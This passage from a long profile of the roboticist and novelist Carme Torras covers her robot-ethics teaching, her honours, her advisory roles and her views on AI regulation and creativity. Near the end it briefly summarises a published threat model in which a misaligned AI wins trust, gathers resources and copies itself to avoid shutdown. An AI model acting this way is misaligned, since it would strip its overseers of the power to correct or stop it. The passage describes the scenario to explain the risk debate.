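It is less clear whether students learn more ethics this way. The best support Torras cites is from Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei, who reported on a course in science fiction and computer ethics after teaching it five times at the University of Kentucky and twice at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They found that stories engage students and let them discuss emotionally charged issues without making the discussion personal. This is the judgement of experienced teachers, but they had chosen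 the method themselves. In a stronger test, one group would read scenes from a novel, another would read ordinary case studies, and examiners would compare the students' reasoning without knowing who had read what.

Torras's 2024 review grew out of teaching the course. In it, she sorts the ethical problems of social robots into eight categories, each based on a question from the course.

| Category | Question | A case |
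|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Could a robot's decisions undermine it? | A care robot touches a patient without telling or asking them first. |
| Human autonomy | Where does help become dependency? | A robot keeps a child from every risk, so she never learns to look after herself. |
| Transparency | Should designers rule out deception? | An elderly man believes that his robot assistant cares about him. |
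| Emotional bonding | May robots be emotional substitutes for people? | Relatives stop visiting because the robot has taken over the care. |
| Privacy and safety | When does society's safety outweigh privacy? | A hacker uses a robot vacuum cleaner to spy on a family. |
| Justice | What kinds of discrimination could robots cause? | A robot often misreads the faces of a minority because its training data included few of them. |
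| Freedom | Could someone use robots to control people? | A government has household robots nudge their owners towards the ruling party. |
| Responsibility | What do roboticists owe to society and future generations? | A roboticist reads a wildly exaggerated news story about a robot and has to decide whether to call the reporter. |

The first five categories concern one person and one robot, and the last three concern society. Torras says the boundaries are loose. A robot that distracts its owner from eating between meals supports his autonomy if he asked it to. If his insurer or the government chose the setting, the same behaviour raises a question of freedom. So it matters who controls the nudge. Designers can leave it off until the user selects it, turn it on by default but let the user change it, or make it impossible to switch off.

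### Is the ethics of care robots too narrow?

Torras and the philosophers Júlia Pareto Boada and Begoña Román Maestre have also criticised her own field's approach to ethics. For *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics* (2021), they searched a large database of scholarly literature and found 56 publications that raised 26 ethical issues, which they grouped under well-being, care and justice. They included publications that only mentioned an issue, so the numbers reflect what people worry about rather than how well they argue.

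In *Ethics for social robotics* (2022), Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras then set out three faults in this literature. It concentrates more on how a robot affects the individual who uses it than on the care system around that person. It uses important concepts too narrowly, treating freedom as the absence of interference and responsibility as liability for harm. And it seldom discusses what the robots are for, which matters because the purpose of an activity determines which values are at stake. A robot at a hotel reception desk and one that helps with cognitive rehabilitation may both talk to people, but rehabilitation has its own goals, which a good rehabilitation robot has to serve.

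Torras's 2024 review partly answers this criticism. Three of its eight categories are about society, and the one on freedom includes the capacity to choose the reasons for one's own choices. The other five are still about a person and a robot. Her case against robot nannies is open to the same objection, since it is almost entirely about what happens between the child and the machine. Asking what a robot nanny is *for* would lead to parents' working hours and the price of childcare, and perhaps to solutions without a robot.

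### Did the novel shape the robots?

Torras told Pou that while writing *La mutació sentimental* she thought about how she wanted robots to be, and ended up designing the social robots that her group has worked on since. The novel won its prize in 2007 and the group's first project on helping people dress started in 2015, which is consistent with her account.

Torras has also told the story the other way round, writing in the 2020 essay that her research on assistive robotics made her worry about its social effects, and that this worry led her to try fiction. This version fits the dates less well, because her household work had only just begun in 2007, with the robot that put plates in the dishwasher, and she had published her first novel four years before. Most likely the fiction and the new research developed together, which is roughly what she means when she says that they inspire each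 other.

The robots offer only partial support. The cognitive-training robot is the closest to the creativity prosthesis, because it makes patients think. It first tells them which line the right token is on or what colour it is, and it picks up the token and places it for them only at the highest level of help. But these hints have a documented source outside the novel. The team worked out the design with a doctor, a therapist and a social worker, and copied an exercise that therapists already used. For the dressing robots, Torras and Alenyà give patients' needs and a gap in the research as the reasons for choosing cloth. The novel may well have influenced what Torras wanted from a robot, but crediting it with "everything we work on", as she did to Pou, goes too far. Its influence on her ethics is much easier to trace, from the novel through the course to the eight categories.

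### Utopias and warnings

In the same interview, Torras said that science fiction writers have a responsibility to build more utopias, because people who read only dystopias come to believe in them and the prophecy becomes self-fulfilling. This position is odd given her own novel *La mutació sentimental*, in which robots have helped to wipe out human feelings. On the cover of *The Vestigial Heart*, the novelist Ian Watson writes that its robot guardian angels "may be cradling us toward extinction". Torras also calls the television series *Black Mirror*, which takes technologies to their worst consequences, a masterpiece.

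A warning has the opposite effect to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because readers who dislike the future it shows try to prevent it. Both effects are possible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether the story leaves readers anything to do. Torras's novel leaves them something to do, since people can still choose which robots to build and buy. She offers no evidence that dystopias make people give up, though others share her concern. The novelist Neal Stephenson complained in a speech that scientists no longer attempted great things. The president of Arizona State University replied that perhaps writers were to blame, for failing to give scientists an ambitious future to work towards. The speech led the university to found its Center for Science and Imagination in 2012.

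In the debate with Delicado Moratalla, Torras sketched her own utopia, in which robots take over repetitive tasks, people share the remaining work more fairly, and everyone has more time for culture. She admitted that this might be pure utopia, but was sure it would not happen unless society fought for it.

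## Academies, prizes and advice on AI

Torras received her earlier honours while she worked on neural networks, geometry and robot movement. Since 2020, juries and governments have also cited her work on care robots and ethics, and her fiction.

### Academies and fellowships

The European Association for Artificial Intelligence made Torras a fellow in 2007, and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, did so in 2019. She became a member of Academia Europaea, which covers all disciplines, in 2010, of the Reial Acadèmia de Ciències i Arts de Barcelona in 2013, and of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy, in 2017.

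Her group moved into care robotics only around 2014, so the honours up to 2013 must be mainly for her earlier work. When the Barcelona academy formally received her on 16 February 2017, she spoke about the challenges of assistive robotics (Torras, 2017, *Els reptes de la robòtica assistencial*). Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering received her on 20 February 2024 and gave her a medal that had belonged to the mining engineer Adriano García-Loygorri.

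### Prizes and the reasons for them

The Catalan government gave Torras its Narcís Monturiol medal for scientific and technological merit in 2000. In 2019 she won the Julio Peláez prize, which a private foundation awards to women who are pioneers in physics, chemistry or mathematics.

She won two national research awards for 2020. She shared the Catalan one, worth 40,000 euros, with the HIV researcher Bonaventura Clotet. According to UPC's *Carme Torras, specialist in robotics and artificial intelligence, and Bonaventura Clotet* (2020), the jury chose her for her research on AI and assistive robotics, and also praised her promotion of ethics and her work explaining these subjects to schools and the public.

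The Catalan research foundation FCRI, which gives the prize jointly with the government, went further in its *Resums curriculars guardonats PNR 2020*, crediting her with a new style of engineering based on biology and psychology, combined with physics and new algorithms. That is generous, because her robots draw little on research into crayfish.

The Spanish award, worth 30,000 euros, is for mathematics and information technology. In the Ministerio de Ciencia e Innovación's *Orden CIN/1147/2020, de 26 de noviembre* (2020), the jury cites her pioneering contributions to intelligent robotics, especially social robotics, and her contribution to the progress of technology and society, but does not mention ethics or fiction.

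Torras received a prize for her career in robotics at the Nit de la Robòtica, a gathering of the Catalan robotics industry. The award was partly for promoting ethical principles, according to FIB's *La Nit de la Robòtica awards Carme Torras for her professional career* (2022). In 2024 the Catalan government awarded her the Creu de Sant Jordi, one of its highest honours. FIB's *Carme Torras, Sant Jordi Cross 2024* (2026) reports that she was chosen for her outstanding career and her versatility as a scientist and prominent science fiction writer. Her latest honour is an honorary doctorate from Universitat Jaume I in Castelló. Herrero-Andreu Tamarit (2026), in *La UJI investirá como doctores honoris causa a Ramon López de Mántaras*, gives the date of the ceremony as 24 November 2026. López de Mántaras, an AI researcher at CSIC, received the same degree that day.

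### The ERC grant as an honour

Although an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) funds future research, it counts as a prize because of how researchers win it. They propose their own topics, and expert panels judge the proposals solely on excellence, according to the ERC's *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2021). CORDIS's *ERC Advanced Grant* adds that applicants must already be established research leaders and show that their plan is groundbreaking, ambitious and feasible.

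The panels also look at what an applicant has achieved in the last ten years. The European Research Council's *Track record requirements ERC* allows applicants to list prizes and academy memberships. Earlier honours can therefore help someone win a grant, which then counts as another honour. This makes a long list of distinctions weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

In Torras's round of Advanced Grants, the European Research Council (ERC) awarded 540 million euros to 231 researchers (European Research Council, *ERC Advanced Grants*, 2017). *ERC 2016 Advanced Grants Announced* (Mikalsen, 2017) gives the success rate as 9.6%, which implies about 2,400 applications. Torras's grant was almost exactly the standard maximum.

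Sources date her grant to 2016, 2017 or 2018. She applied to the 2016 call, the CLOTHILDE project announced the result on 27 March 2017, and the project started in January 2018.

At the honorary doctorate ceremony, Ángel Pascual del Pobil, the professor who gave the speech in her honour, said that Torras was the first person in Spain, and the first woman in Europe, to win such a grant in robotics, according to Notícies Dígitals' *Carme Torras i Ramon López de Mántaras adverteixen dels riscos d'una IA* (2026).

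Torras at best tied for first in Europe. Aude Billard, who works on robot learning at EPFL in Lausanne, won an Advanced Grant for a project called Skill Acquisition in Humans and Robots, according to EPFL's *Prof. Aude Billard awarded with an ERC Advanced Grant* (2017). *Project "SAHR" data sheet* places Billard's project in the 2016 call, and CORDIS lists Torras's project, CLOTHILDE, under the same call. Billard's grant doesn't affect whether Torras was the first in Spain, because Billard works in Switzerland.

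### Editing, evaluating and advising

Torras was an associate editor and then a senior editor of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* between 2010 and 2018. The computer scientist Pere Brunet, who replied to her speech at the engineering academy, calls it the most prestigious journal in the field. Editors choose the reviewers and weigh their reports, so she had some influence over what the journal published. She was also associate vice-president for publications of the IEEE's robotics society in 2011 and 2012, and sat on its administrative committee from 2016 to 2018.

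Torras also held posts that involved judging research. She served twice on CSIC's committee for physical sciences and technologies, where she and her colleagues tried to introduce international evaluation panels. From 2017 to 2019 she sat on the scientific and technical committee, the main advisory body of Spain's state research agency. She advised the Swiss national centre for robotics from 2016 to 2022.

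She advises on AI and ethics through several bodies. The last column of the table gives the most recent date at which a source confirms each role.

| Body | What it does | Torras's role | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIC ethics committee | Advises CSIC on the ethics of research | Vice-president | 2024 or later |
| UPC ethics committee | Considers ethical questions in the university's research | Member since 2020 | July 2023 |
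| Spanish government's advisory council on AI | Advises the government on AI policy | Member since 2020 | February 2024 |
| Catalan government's advisory committee on ethics in AI | Advises the Catalan government | Member since 2020 | July 2023 |
| Observatory of Ethics in AI of Catalonia | Studies the ethical and social effects of AI | Member | 2024 or later |
| ValgrAI | Runs a Valencian graduate school and research network in AI | Member of its international scientific council | November 2026 |
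| AIHub-CSIC | Connects CSIC's researchers in AI | Co-coordinator | February 2024 |

The dates "2024 or later" come from an undated speaker biography for 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona. The biography mentions the Creu de Sant Jordi. The government bodies can give advice but cannot make law. They advise as a group, so it is hard to trace any particular rule to Torras. Her own views are easier to follow in her speeches and interviews.

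### Regulation and education

Torras told Pou in February 2024 that she was much more worried about AI than about robotics, because robots are physical objects that take time to spread, while an application can reach everyone's phone in a second. She thought AI had "got out of hand" because companies had deployed it faster than anyone could regulate it. She thought there was still time to regulate robotics, and that many rules already existed.

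The examples she gave the engineering academy that month were a European Parliament resolution on robotics, the European expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI and an IEEE report on ethical design. None of them is binding law. Torras also argued that certifying a robot as ethical is not enough, and that regulators should look at how people use it and what effects its deployment has. A feeding robot might pass every safety test, for example, and still leave patients lonelier if a hospital used it as a reason to cut staff. For her, a central question is how much autonomy robots should have in decisions, above all in health care.

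In her talk at the Bankinter Innovation Foundation, Torras said that a robot moving around a home can record sensitive information without the people there fully realising it. She therefore wants rules on what data social robots may collect, how companies store it and what they may use it for.

Torras told the academy that regulation is necessary but training even more so, from primary school to university and especially for the engineers and computer scientists who build these systems. She cited Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who wants ethical reasoning taught throughout technical degrees so that students ask whether they should build something as well as how. For the general public, Torras recommends a free Finnish course on the basics of AI, now available in Catalan. She says it helps people see that there is no magic behind the technology, so they fear it less and judge its risks better.

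Torras told Pou that almost everybody in Finland had taken the course. She probably meant Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018. Their aim was to reach 1% of Finns, so her claim is a large exaggeration.

Her comparison with cars also fits her argument less well than it seems. She said that most people drive without knowing exactly how a car works, which is true, but driving tests, traffic law and compulsory safety standards keep them fairly safe. Likewise, a patient who understands neural networks still cannot tell what a robot's manufacturer does with the recordings. Education helps people with the choices they get to make, but they depend on regulators for the rest.

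### Does generative AI weaken independent thought?

In her lecture at the honorary doctorate ceremony, Torras repeated her call for regulation and education almost word for word. She put new emphasis on generative AI, warning that using it indiscriminately can erode people's capacity for independent thought, abstraction and logical argument. This extends her older worry that people lose skills they hand over to machines. In 2024 her main example of uncritical use had been a doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis without checking it, where the danger was a wrong decision rather than a lasting change in the person.

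A large experiment in a Turkish secondary school supports part of the warning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a tutoring version that gave hints designed with teachers, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

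This fits Torras's wording well, because the damage depended on how pupils used the tool. But the experiment covered a few lessons in one subject, and it showed pupils failing to learn something new. Torras's claim is broader and concerns the erosion of faculties people already have. Testing it would require following adults for years and comparing their unaided reasoning with that of similar people who used AI less.

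Mary Burns, co-author of a Brookings Institution study, broadly agrees with Torras about AI in schools. Burns says in ProFuturo's *AI in Education* that the risks may currently outweigh the benefits. She also thinks that enthusiasm for the technology may exceed what the evidence supports.

### Can machines leave a "closed universe"?

Torras also gave Pou her views on machine creativity and human extinction. Notícies Dígitals reported no mention of either subject in the November 2026 lecture.

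On creativity, Torras said that a machine basically does statistics on a lot of data and explores possible paths from known starting points. Pou raised the example of AlphaGo, which beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that looked like a mistake. Torras replied that a fast machine can look much further ahead and find very strange paths, but that these paths already exist within the game. She said machines work in a "closed universe", while people can discover things outside one, or at least believe they can.

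A mathematical result from October 2026 is a harder case than go. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems whose best solution takes too long to find, so programmers settle for an approximate one. It implies that for many of these problems no fast method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, unless a large class of problems that look hard are in fact easy. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

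Whether this refutes Torras depends on what she meant by a closed universe. She seems to have meant a space that people can describe in advance, "because that is what is programmed". If so, the proof counts strongly against her, since an expert on the problem did not recognise the construction as one that already existed. If she meant the broader space of everything that follows from the rules, the proof lies inside it, as AlphaGo's move did, but so does every proof by a human mathematician, and the idea no longer distinguishes people from machines.

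A defender could reply that people still chose the question, as the computer scientist Subhash Khot did when he proposed the conjecture in 2002. That may be a real difference, but the distinction Torras made was about discovery. She was also less certain than the phrase "closed universe" suggests. When Pou asked whether people might be limited in the same way, she said we don't know.

### Is humanity the greater danger?

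When Pou then asked about the fear that AI could threaten civilisation, Torras said she thought humanity was more likely to eliminate itself. She quoted the archaeologist Eudald Carbonell, who had said on television that human stupidity is enough to do that without AI. She added that people are already destroying the planet without any outside force, and that decisions and responsibility ultimately lie with humans.

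Someone can think nuclear war or environmental collapse more likely than an AI catastrophe and still consider the risk from AI far too high, so the comparison does little to show that the risk is small. The danger from AI also overlaps with the danger from people, because an AI catastrophe would begin with people deciding to build and release the system.

Researchers who worry about loss of control mainly dispute that humans will keep making the decisions. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warn that companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure those goals are the intended ones. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. People would still be responsible for having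 built it, but they might no longer be able to stop it.

This is a forecast, and it depends on how capable future systems become and how well developers learn to control them. Yet Torras's examples show how a milder version could begin. She described an experiment in which radiologists and a machine each had a 5% error rate, which fell to 1% when the radiologists reviewed the machine's diagnoses. But she said a doctor may accept the machine's result without looking, just as the driver of an automated car may be distracted when they need to take over. Torras concludes that the problem is always human, but in both cases the machine in effect decides while a person is formally in charge.
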